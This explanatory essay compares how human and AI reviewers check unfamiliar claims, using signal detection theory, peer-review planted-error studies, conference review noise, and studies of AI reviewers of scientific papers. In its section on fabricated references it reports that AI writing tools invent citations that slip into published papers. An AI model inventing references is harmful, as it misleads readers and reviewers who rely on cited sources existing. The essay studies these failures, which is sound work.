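# How AI and human evaluators differ in checking unfamiliar claims

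## What does it mean to check a claim that is new to you?

An unfamiliar claim is a statement that an evaluator has not met before and cannot confirm from memory. The evaluator may be a referee with a new paper, an auditor with a company's accounts, or a language model (a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of text) asked to review either. People have always had to judge such claims. AI systems now judge them too, and they also produce a growing share of the claims that need checking. We need some vocabulary to compare human and AI evaluators, because "who is better at checking?" is really several questions.

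Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, invented a company called Aurex to find out how language models weigh conflicting evidence. In their example, an analyst at an investment firm tells colleagues that Aurex keeps 75% of its customers. The analyst ran 18 months of sales records, covering 2,400 accounts, through a statistical model and reports a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range in which the true figure plausibly lies) of 74.97% to 75.03%. No reader could confirm this claim from memory, but the message looks like thousands that people send at work.

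A colleague could start by considering the source. The analyst has the data and knows how to use it, which makes the claim more credible. But in one version of the message, the analyst also mentions having brought Aurex to the firm, which is a reason to be more sceptical.

Or the colleague could check whether the claim's numbers are consistent with each other. With 2,400 accounts and a rate of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should extend about 1.7 points either side of the estimate. The analyst's interval extends only 0.03 points, which would require roughly eight million accounts.

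The remaining option is to look for outside evidence. A bank's research note puts Aurex's retention at 48%, an executive at a firm that works with Aurex cites 45% from the firm's internal tracking, and a senior partner feels it is around 85%.

These checks don't settle whether the claim is true. The impossible interval proves that the reported statistics cannot have come from the study described, but retention might still be 75% (perhaps somebody misplaced a decimal point). If the analyst had reported a plausible interval of 72% to 78%, as in another version of the message, the claim would have passed the consistency test but still contradicted the bank. The outside evidence consists of statements from three more people, each of which also needs checking.

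The consistency test also depends on what the evaluator knows. In another of Pradhan and Goley's scenarios, a marketing analyst tests an advertising campaign across 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the advertisements did nothing. The test compares the actual split of the regions into two groups of seven with every other possible split. There are 3,432 splits, so the smallest p-value the test can produce is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The reported figure is about a tenth of that, so it must be wrong. A reader who has never met this kind of test would see an impressive number and miss the error.

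### Vigilance towards the source and towards the content

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans depend so heavily on what others tell them, and others so often have an interest in misleading them, that communication could not have stayed worthwhile without some mental defence against misinformation. They call this defence epistemic vigilance and divide it into vigilance towards the source (whom to believe) and vigilance towards the content (what to believe). This division has proved useful, although the paper is a synthesis that proposes a research programme and, as they acknowledge, does not argue each part in detail.

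A reliable source has to be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both vary with the topic and the audience. Someone may give good advice about Japanese prints in general but not about one she is selling. Tracking these differences takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated strangers' faces for trustworthiness after a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. Even trained people find it hard to detect a lie from a speaker's behaviour.

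Some claims can be judged by their content alone. A reader can accept a valid proof without trusting the person who wrote it, and a man who says aloud that he is mute refutes himself. Most claims are not so clearly true or false, and the evaluator has to compare them with other beliefs. Sperber and colleagues think that people do much of this comparison without extra effort, because understanding a sentence already involves calling up a few related beliefs. If the sentence clashes with those beliefs, the listener notices. Suppose Lucy says that Gil is 22, and the listener had thought that Gil was a doctor. Medical training takes many years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor, and the listener drops whichever belief was weaker.

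This implies, though the paper does not dwell on it, that the check is weakest where a claim is most unfamiliar, because the listener has few related beliefs that could conflict with it. A well-known experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues fits this. They showed people sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the sentence was true or false. When the experimenters distracted people during the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true. Gilbert concluded that the mind accepts a claim first and examines it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues object that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna is. In later experiments, the automatic acceptance disappeared when a statement's falsity would tell the listener something, as with "Patrick is a good father". The objection seems fair,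 but the Aurex figure falls between these cases, because the partners care very much whether it is right and know almost nothing that could contradict it.

On this account, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust but is compatible with trust. For example, people walk through a crowded street without fear because they are all paying some attention to one another.

### Why scepticism is not accuracy

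It is tempting to line evaluators up from credulous to sceptical and to suppose that the accurate ones stand at the sceptical end. Pradhan and Goley's experiment has a neat counterexample. They gave six language models, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one claim at a time and asked for a statistical review. All six models criticised every claim, including every valid one. Nobody could call that credulous, but a verdict that comes out the same for good and bad claims is worth nothing. (The text of the reviews was worth more than the verdicts, since the models nearly always named the specific flaw in the Aurex interval.)

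An evaluator can err by letting a false claim pass (a miss) or by flagging a true claim as wrong (a false alarm). Becoming more suspicious reduces misses but increases false alarms, and becoming more trusting does the opposite. Neither change makes the evaluator better at telling true claims from false ones.

Signal detection theory treats an evaluator's ability to distinguish true and false claims separately from the evaluator's readiness to flag a claim. The theory applies to any decision based on noisy evidence, and *Signal Detection Theory* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives medical tests and verdicts on defendants as examples. In this case, each claim arouses some amount of suspicion in the evaluator. False claims arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so true and false claims form two overlapping bell curves. Discrimination is the distance between the curves.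 The evaluator flags every claim above a chosen cut-off, called the response criterion, which is a policy the evaluator can change at will.

Both can be worked out from two numbers, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a standard guide. Let H be the share of false claims that the evaluator flags, and F the share of true claims that the evaluator flags. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

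d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Both formulas can be derived by centring the curve for true claims at 0 and the curve for false claims at d′, each with a standard deviation of 1, and putting the cut-off at k. The share of true claims above k is F, so k = −z(F). The share of false claims above k is H, so d′ − k = z(H). Substituting for k gives the formula for d′. The criterion c is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between the curves, k − d′/2, which simplifies to the second formula. The evaluator is reluctant to flag claims when c is positive and quick to flag them when c is negative.

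Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false. Evaluator A flags 80% of the false claims and 30% of the true ones. Evaluator B flags 50% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught (of 100) | 80 | 50 |
| Misses | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms (of 900 true claims) | 270 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80 of 350 (23%) | 50 of 95 (53%) |
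| Discrimination, d′ | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| Criterion, c | −0.16 | 0.82 |

B is better at telling true claims from false ones, although it catches far fewer false claims. The theory predicts that if B lowered its cut-off enough to catch 80 false claims, as A does, it would raise about 190 false alarms, compared with A's 270.

A is still the better evaluator for some jobs. As they stand, A catches 30 more false claims than B and raises 225 more false alarms, or 7.5 extra false alarms for each extra catch. That is worth accepting when checking the safety case of a nuclear plant, but probably not for a journal editor who needs an afternoon to check each flag. The share of flags that are right also depends on how common false claims are. If 500 of the 1,000 claims were false, 73% of A's flags and 91% of B's would be right, with no change in the skill of either.

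Percentage correct is a worse guide than any of these, because an evaluator who accepts all 1,000 claims without reading them gets 90% right. That is close to B's 90.5% and well above A's 71%.

The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same spread, which a single pair of H and F cannot test. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, therefore prefer to collect graded ratings and plot H against F at many cut-offs, which gives a receiver operating characteristic curve. They used this method to reanalyse five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two browser games that teach players the tricks of online misinformation. Earlier work had concluded that the games helped people spot fake news. In the reanalysis, when the true and fake items were comparable, players had only become more likely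 to call news false, whether it was true or fake.

The finding is in dispute. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos of this type improved discrimination without making people more sceptical across the board. Its dataset is much larger than the earlier one, but the earlier result held for comparable items, so much depends on how comparable the items were in the 33 experiments. Both teams accept improved discrimination as the test of success, and a fall in belief in fake news is not enough to show it.

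A credulous evaluator, then, needs a diagnosis before a cure. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, distinguish people who cannot tell true from false, people who accept nearly everything, and people who accept whatever suits their side. Training in analysis might help somebody who cannot tell true from false, and would probably do little for a partisan. (Anyone who goes on to read this literature should know that it usually treats true news as the thing to detect. What Hubeny and colleagues call a false alarm, which is believing a falsehood, is a miss in the vocabulary of error checking.)

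People do not necessarily lean towards belief. Hubeny and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people have a low threshold for accepting information, which is reasonable because most of what they meet is true. But Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people were modestly better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true. Taking part in an experiment about the accuracy of news may make people more sceptical, so they might not show the same tendency in ordinary reading.

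### How sure is the evaluator?

Besides flagging a claim or letting it pass, evaluators can state how confident they are. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated evaluator gives each of 100 claims an 80% chance of being false, about 80 of them will be false.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which meteorologists devised for grading weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be the case, with 1 for false and 0 for true. Suppose an evaluator gives a claim a 90% chance of being false:

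- If the claim is false, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- If the claim is true, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Lower is better, and an evaluator who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

An evaluator can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. One that gives each of the 1,000 claims a 10% chance of being false is an example, and its Brier score is 0.09. Evaluator B, which states each verdict with total certainty, scores slightly worse, at 0.095. If B instead gave a 53% chance of being false to the claims it flags and 5.5% to those it passes, which is how often each group is in fact false, its score would improve to 0.071. B would still flag the same claims, and only its stated confidence would change. This arithmetic doesn't show how people and models compare, which has to be measured.

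### Unfamiliar to whom?

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers. Developers set them by training the model first to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and then to follow instructions and answer questions. The parameters normally stay fixed once people are using the model, and anything the model recalls without looking it up comes from them.

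Every model has a training cut-off, the date after which its training data contains nothing. If the cut-off was in the spring, the data won't include the score of Saturday's football match, which a child who watched it knows. Other claims are new to many people but not to a model. For example, the lower limit on a p-value from 14 regions is well known to statisticians and appears in plenty of text from before any recent cut-off, but most people with a marketing budget have never heard of it. Some claims, such as Aurex's retention rate, are new to both people and models.

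A model may be unfamiliar with a fact from before its training cut-off, because a fact that appeared once in an obscure report may have left no usable trace in the parameters. A search tool does not make recent events familiar either. It lets the model fetch Saturday's match report, but the model still has to assess the source and the content, as any reader would. If the report conflicts with the older data, the kind of coherence check that Sperber and colleagues describe can count against a true claim.

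This matters for AI oversight because people increasingly judge work that they did not do and cannot easily follow. For example, a manager might approve code that an AI system wrote overnight, or a mathematician might receive a long proof from one. The source is difficult to check because a model's track record may belong to a version that its developer has already replaced. Checking the content requires understanding it, which can take longer than producing it did. Outside evidence may not exist if nobody else has attempted the problem.

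Often the person does not even see the claim. In the Aurex scenario, the senior partner has a meeting with the investment committee later that day and asks an AI assistant in the discussion thread for its best estimate of the retention rate. The assistant reads the messages and answers with one number and a brief explanation. A partner who takes only the number into the meeting has no confidence interval to check and can judge the number only by the assistant's track record, if anyone has kept one.

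## How well do human reviewers catch false claims?

Most of the evidence on how well humans catch false claims comes from scientific peer review, in which a journal or conference asks researchers to read a new paper and advise whether to publish it. The reviewers know the field, though the paper's claims are new to them. These are about the best conditions a human checker can hope for, so the results are a fairer standard for AI reviewers than perfection is.

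### Planted errors in medical papers

The most direct way to test reviewers is to put mistakes into a paper and count how many they report. William Baxt and colleagues did this at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in 1998. They wrote a paper about a fictitious trial of the drug propranolol for migraine, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The journal's reviewers returned 203 reports. On average, reviewers found about a third of the major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

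Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, to test whether reviewers do better when they don't know who the authors are or when they have to sign their reports. Reviewers found about two of the weaknesses on average, and neither change made a difference to that number. But reviewers who didn't know the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, though the confidence interval just reached no effect. If this difference is real, knowing the names made reviewers harsher without helping them find more weaknesses.

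In the largest of these studies, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method.

| Study | Major errors planted | Average found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | about 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | about 2 | 25% |
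| Schroter and colleagues, paper 1 | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, paper 2 | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, paper 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

(Godlee's team did not separate major weaknesses from minor ones, so all eight are in the table.)

Reviewers in Godlee's study who didn't know they were being studied did about as well as the rest, which suggests that knowing made little difference. Reviewers also miss real problems, which may differ from planted errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real trial reports in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies.

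Reviewers who did not reject the papers found even fewer errors than those who did. A reviewer who has found three fatal flaws can reject a paper and stop reading, which would explain a low count among those who rejected the papers but not among the others. Schroter's reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a method of assigning patients to treatments that favoured one side. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

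Journals usually ask more than one reviewer to check a paper. If each reviewer independently has a 29% chance of finding any given error, three reviewers will together find 64% of the errors on average (1 − 0.71³). The real figure is lower because some errors are easier to find than others, so reviewers tend to find the same ones.

Training doesn't help much. Schroter's team gave some reviewers a face-to-face course and others a self-teaching package. The Cochrane review *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reports that trained reviewers caught 3.25 of nine errors on average and untrained reviewers caught 2.7, and rates the certainty of this result as low. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a group that promotes open peer review, the benefit had disappeared six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, so it may have partly taught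 them to complain more readily.

These studies can't show how well reviewers tell false claims from true ones, because they count misses but not false alarms. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would get a perfect score. The share of planted errors found is H from the previous section, but that calculation also requires F, the false alarm rate.

### The lichen paper

The journalist John Bohannon tested journals rather than individual reviewers. For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (*Science*, 2013), he wrote a deliberately dull paper claiming that a molecule from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells. He sent versions of it, under the names of invented scientists at invented African institutes, to 304 open-access journals, which typically charge authors rather than readers.

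The paper was hopelessly flawed. According to the caption of its main graph, the effect grew with the dose, but the plotted effect was the same at every dose. The treated cells were exposed to alcohol, which kills cells, but the comparison cells were not. A second experiment tested whether the molecule made cells more sensitive to radiation, but the comparison cells received no radiation.

By the time the article went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper (62% of those that had reached a decision) and 98 had rejected it. Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so the result can't show that open-access journals are worse than others. He agreed that this was a limitation when Retraction Watch raised the lack of a control group in *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). He also sent no sound papers, and the journals that rejected his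 paper may reject most submissions.

It is also unclear how many people the paper fooled. About 60% of the decisions showed no sign of peer review. Of the 106 journals that visibly did some reviewing, 70% accepted the paper, but most of the comments concerned layout and language. Reviewers commented on the scientific problems in only 36 submissions, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. A journal that collects a fee on acceptance has a reason not to check closely, and acceptance rates varied accordingly, with 82% of the publishers on a well-known blacklist accepting the paper, compared with 45% of those in a directory of reputable open-access journals.

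### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice given about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the 2014 experiment as the conference's chairs, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%) in the 2021 repeat.

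Disagreement was higher among accepted papers. In both years, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other (50.6% in 2021). If the committees had accepted papers at random, the 2021 figure would have been about 77%, so they did better than chance.

This disagreement between committees is noise, or scatter in their judgements. It widens the two bell curves of signal detection theory, which makes good and bad papers harder to tell apart wherever a committee puts its cut-off. Credulity, a lean towards accepting, is a different problem, since two committees that accepted everything would agree perfectly. A conference that accepts about a quarter of its submissions also leaves its committees little room to be credulous overall.

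To find where the scatter came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + habit of the reviewer + this reviewer's opinion of this paper

The middle term covers reviewers who score everything high or everything low, and the chairs could correct for it. The first term had a variance of 1.28 and the last 1.27, so about half of the variance in corrected scores came from views that the other reviewers did not share. The true share may be larger. Based on those variances, the averages of three reviewers from each committee should have correlated at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, but the measured correlation was 0.55.

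Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since reviewers judge novelty and interest as well as rigour, and there may be no right answer about which paper is more interesting. The experiments didn't measure how often a committee accepted a false result. However, the 2021 chairs looked for fatal flaws in papers the committees disagreed on, and rejected four that one committee had wanted to accept. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. These cases are a small share of the 203 disputed papers, but they can't include flaws that both committees missed.

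A committee's unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it looks. On 24 of the duplicated papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite verdicts. They also disagreed about which papers to flag for an ethics review. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but they flagged only three of the same papers.

Cortes and Lawrence also compared review scores with later citations. They found no significant correlation among the papers accepted in 2014, but they did find one among the rejected papers. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure, and accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to see. Still, error checking mostly requires identifying poor work.

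The noise does not seem limited to those two years. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates it from the 2017 to 2025 records of ICLR, another machine learning conference. Its simulations of three-reviewer committees produce the same rate of disagreement as in 2021.

### References to papers that do not exist

The most basic claim in a scientific paper is that the works it cites exist. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, and his colleagues checked this in *Fabricated citations*, a letter that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. Their automated system scanned 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the system checked 97.1 million references. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports that it found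 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers.

Press reports mix two units here. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) counts papers that contain at least one invented reference:

- one in 2,828 in 2023
- one in 458 in 2025
- one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

That is about a tenfold rise. The twelvefold rise in many headlines is in the number of invented references, which grew faster because some papers contain several. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were invented. Over the whole period, only about one in 24,000 references was invented.

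The true number is probably higher. The team left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed number (the identifier assigned by the main index of medical papers), and an invented paper may well lack one. According to Practical Neurology, the validation estimated how many of the system's flags were right, but not how many inventions it missed. The audit could not establish the cause of the rise, which began in earnest in mid-2024. That timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but Topaz also blames paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale.

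The audit gives no catch rate for reviewers, because nobody knows how many invented references they stopped before publication. It does show that they miss invented references that are easy to catch. Anyone with a search engine can find out whether a paper exists, but reviewers mostly don't look, and 98.4% of the affected papers had received neither a correction nor a retraction when the team checked. Topaz told 林姿辰 (Lin Zichen, 2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had once used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked all the references himself, because he knew that such tools invent them. He still missed an invented one, which the journal's editor queried.

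### Doctors and invented findings

Doctors read a paper's abstract (its opening summary) to decide whether to do something differently, while reviewers expect to look for faults. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a survey of 20 emergency physicians and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals. Each read four abstracts written by OpenAI's GPT-5. Half made accurate claims, and half made false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors would have acted on 31 of the 40 true abstracts and 23 of the 40 false ones.

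This study includes true claims, so we can calculate d′ and the criterion, which we can't do for the planted-error studies. If a refusal to act counts as a flag, H is 17/40 and F is 9/40, which gives a d′ of about 0.57 and a criterion of about 0.47. The doctors leaned towards acceptance and had only a little ability to tell true from false. (Evaluator B in the previous section had a d′ of 1.64.) Yesil writes that the doctors fell for false abstracts almost as often as they accepted true ones, which slightly understates the gap of 20 percentage points. With so few ratings, though, the gap could be due to chance.

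Refusing to act on an abstract also doesn't necessarily mean disbelieving it. A careful doctor might believe it and still want to read the whole paper before changing a treatment. There were also no real patients waiting on the doctors' decisions.

Yesil blames the polished prose, but the study didn't test this explanation because it included no badly written abstracts for comparison. The doctors did give higher marks for accuracy, precision and structure to the abstracts they would act on. But the same model wrote all the abstracts, and true and false ones scored almost identically for structure and grammar.

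### Why people let false claims through

Deception researcher Timothy Levine proposes in his truth-default theory that people presume others are honest and usually don't consider that they might be lying. Suspicion needs a trigger, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from somebody else. Levine thinks this is sensible, because most of what people say is honest and constant suspicion would make communication very difficult.

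Research on lie detection gives the theory some support. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the experiments in 2006 and found that people correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. That gives a d′ of 0.2, where 0 means no ability to tell truths from lies, with a slight bias towards belief. The participants were mostly judging strangers and had no way to check the facts, so the result is weak evidence of how well a reviewer with time to check a manuscript would do.

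The presumption of honesty is common in publishing. After the *European Journal of Chemistry* accepted one of Bohannon's papers, its editor told him that the journal believes the information its authors supply. An invented reference that names real researchers and has a plausible title and date arouses no suspicion. The theory explains the performance of Schroter's reviewers less well. They had every reason to look for mistakes, and a reviewer can miss a biased randomisation without forming any view of the author's honesty.

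A 1993 experiment supports Gilbert's view that belief comes before doubt better than the Hopi experiment in the previous section does. Gilbert and his colleagues had people read crime reports and recommend prison sentences. The readers knew that statements in red were false. To distract some of them, the researchers also had them watch for certain digits on the screen. The distracted readers recommended about 11 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse, and about six when they made it sound milder. For undistracted readers, the difference was only about a year.

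A prison sentence matters more than the meaning of an imaginary Hopi word, so this result partly answers the objection that the readers had no reason to care. However, Gilbert's readers had been told which statements were false. His theory explains why a tired reviewer might fail to discard a claim they already know is wrong, but peer reviewers first have to discover that it is wrong.

Irrelevant technical detail can make false claims harder to catch. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people good and circular explanations of psychological findings, and added a remark about brain scans that explained nothing to half of them. People with no background in neuroscience and students on a neuroscience course found the bad explanations much more satisfying with the remark, but experts did not. Kimmo Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published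 papers, one with an added sentence containing a meaningless equation from an unrelated paper. Participants from the humanities and social sciences tended to rate the research more highly with the equation, but those from mathematics, science and technology didn't.

How much superficial technical detail sways readers depends on their expertise. A physicist sees that an equation is nonsense, but a sociologist may take it as a sign that the authors know something she doesn't. That is often a reasonable assumption, since most equations in published papers do mean something.

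### Are people as gullible as this suggests?

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are, if anything, too hard to persuade. In experiments on advice, they typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's estimate, though going halfway would usually make them more accurate. Propaganda and advertising change fewer minds than their makers hope. Mercier says that when people profess absurd beliefs, the beliefs usually fit what they already thought, or holding them does them no harm. He attributes this resistance to epistemic vigilance, in which people reject a claim by default when it doesn't fit what they already know.

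Several of the results above support his view. The experts resisted the influence of the brain scans, and people with mathematical training resisted that of the equation. Baxt's reviewers did much better at judging the fictitious trial than at finding its errors. 117 of them recommended rejecting it, 67 wanted revisions and only 15 would have accepted it. A reviewer who finds four of ten major errors can still reach the right decision. People also classify false news slightly better than true news, according to the analysis by Pfänder and Altay.

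His point about consequences fits the lichen paper and the invented references. Missing them harmed later readers but had little or no consequence for the journal or reviewer who let them through. "Gullible" seems the wrong word for a journal that accepted a paper nobody there had read.

The planted-error studies are harder to reconcile with Mercier's argument, or at least concern something it leaves out. Schroter's reviewers were experts looking for faults, yet the average one missed six of nine major errors. The defence Mercier describes works when a claim clashes with something the reader knows, but many errors in a paper produce no clash. A paper may omit how many patients dropped out, or its conclusion may be slightly broader than the data allow, and the reader has to think to check. Someone who is very hard to persuade of strange claims can still miss errors like these.

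The German doctors are in the same position. The false abstracts came with plausible explanations, so general medical knowledge gave the doctors little reason to object, and they would have acted on more than half of the abstracts. If the previous section was right that checking by content is weakest where the reader knows least, Mercier's optimism should hold best for familiar subjects. For unfamiliar ones, reviewers have to look up the evidence, and those who do spend about two hours on a paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports this average from the *BMJ* training trial, where reviewers spent a similar amount of time with training (117 minutes) and without it (109).

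## Do AI reviewers find more real problems in new papers than human reviewers do?

AI reviewers are already in regular use. AAAI, a large AI conference, used one to review all 22,977 papers submitted to the main track of its 2026 meeting. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in which over half of the reviewers had used AI tools while refereeing, sometimes against the rules of the journal or conference.

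Most earlier studies measured whether AI reviewers give the same scores or recommend the same decisions as people. Agreement is a poor test of how well a reviewer checks a paper, because the NeurIPS experiments found that two human committees reach different decisions on about a quarter of papers. An AI reviewer can also agree with human referees that a paper should be rejected but give a false reason. Kim and colleagues therefore asked scientists to judge reviews one criticism at a time.

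### Forty-five scientists mark the reviews

The study used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. For each paper, the referees' reports and the manuscript as it stood before review were public. Three AI reviewers read that manuscript: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each worked as an agent, which means it could take many steps and use tools. It could open the supplementary files, run the paper's code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites, where it might have found the finished paper or its reviews. Each reviewer was told to give at most five criticisms, the most important first, with quotations to support each one.

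The researchers also split up to three human reviews of each paper into single criticisms. Then 45 scientists from the papers' own fields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They answered up to three questions about each:

1. Is it correct? The problem has to exist in the paper, and the criticism has to state it clearly. Raters were to say no if they had any doubt.
2. If it is correct, is it significant, marginal (a typo, for example) or not worth keeping?
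3. If it is correct and at least marginal, does it come with enough evidence?

A criticism that fails one question is not judged on the next. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, significant and well evidenced. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviews of each paper, which gives two human standards for comparison.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance if correct (0 to 2) | Well evidenced | Fully positive |
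|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human on the combined measure by about 12 percentage points (confidence interval 3 to 20). The other two models also scored higher than that human, but their leads could be due to chance. All three models clearly beat the lowest-rated human.

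The AI reviewers were also wrong more often than the top-rated human. About 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms and 18% of Gemini's were incorrect, compared with 8% of the human's. The AI reviewers made up for this because their correct criticisms tended to matter more. Whether that is enough depends on who has to deal with the incorrect ones, since an author who knows the paper well can quickly dismiss a false criticism, but an editor may not recognise it as false.

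These ratings are somewhat noisy. A second scientist rated the criticisms of 27 papers, and the two raters agreed on correctness 86% of the time. But because most criticisms are correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time even if each had marked the same share "correct" at random. (Kim and colleagues prefer a measure of agreement that is less sensitive to lopsided ratings, which gives 0.82 out of 1 for correctness.) The two raters agreed on significance only 60% of the time. Random disagreement mostly averages out over 82 papers, though, so it can't easily explain GPT-5.2's lead. Bias could explain it, since the rating sheets apparently labelled the reviews as human or AI, and a scientist with strong feelings about AI might have rated them accordingly.

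### Better criticisms, but fewer of them

GPT-5.2's 60.0% is the share of its criticisms that were rated fully positive. The top-rated human still found more problems, because they made about ten criticisms per review on average and GPT-5.2 made about four. If we count every rating separately, 544 of the human's criticisms and 259 of GPT-5.2's were fully positive. That is roughly five good criticisms per review for the human and 2.4 for GPT-5.2, about the same as the lowest-rated human's 2.2.

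The limit of five makes this count unfair to the AI reviewers. Even if all its criticisms had been perfect, GPT-5.2 could only have matched the top-rated human.

But the limit probably raises the AI reviewers' percentages, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for them. A reviewer limited to five points and told to leave out anything minor will pick the best five. Human referees write for the authors as well as the editor, and they usually mention typos too. The scientists rated 496 of the top-rated humans' 1,066 correct criticisms as marginal or not worth keeping. The instruction to quote evidence must also have helped the AI reviewers on the third question. A fairer test would compare the AI reviewer's five criticisms with the five that the human considered most important.

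Some evidence suggests that a longer list would not have lowered the AI reviewers' quality. Kim and colleagues turned the scientists' ratings into a benchmark in which a language model does the rating. When they let a newer model, GPT-5.4, make up to 15 criticisms instead of five, its average rose from 3.6 to 7.4, and the share rated fully positive barely changed (94% with the lower limit and 95% with the higher). GPT-5.4 also raised 42% of the good human criticisms, up from 27%. However, the automated judge rated criticisms more generously than the scientists did. It rated 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the scientists gave that rating to 60% on nearly the same set of papers.

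The same benchmark shows little sign of rapid progress between model versions. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 with five criticisms did worse overall than GPT-5.2 because it wrote less.

The scientists also compared whole reviews. They considered GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one on 48.6% of papers, and each of the other models' reviews at least as good on just under a third. The best human review was better than GPT-5.2's on about half of the papers, even though a smaller share of the human review's criticisms were fully positive. The best human review is a demanding standard, because the scientists chose it after reading all the reviews, and an author can't count on getting that referee.

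### What only one side noticed

About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms (26%) had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. The scientists rated 82% of these correct, close to the rate for the AI's other criticisms. They rated slightly fewer of them fully positive (48% compared with 55%), so the humans had already caught more of the important problems. About one AI criticism in eight (26% × 48%) was both new and fully positive, or one for every two AI reviews. An editor who already has three referees' reports could expect roughly that much from adding an AI review.

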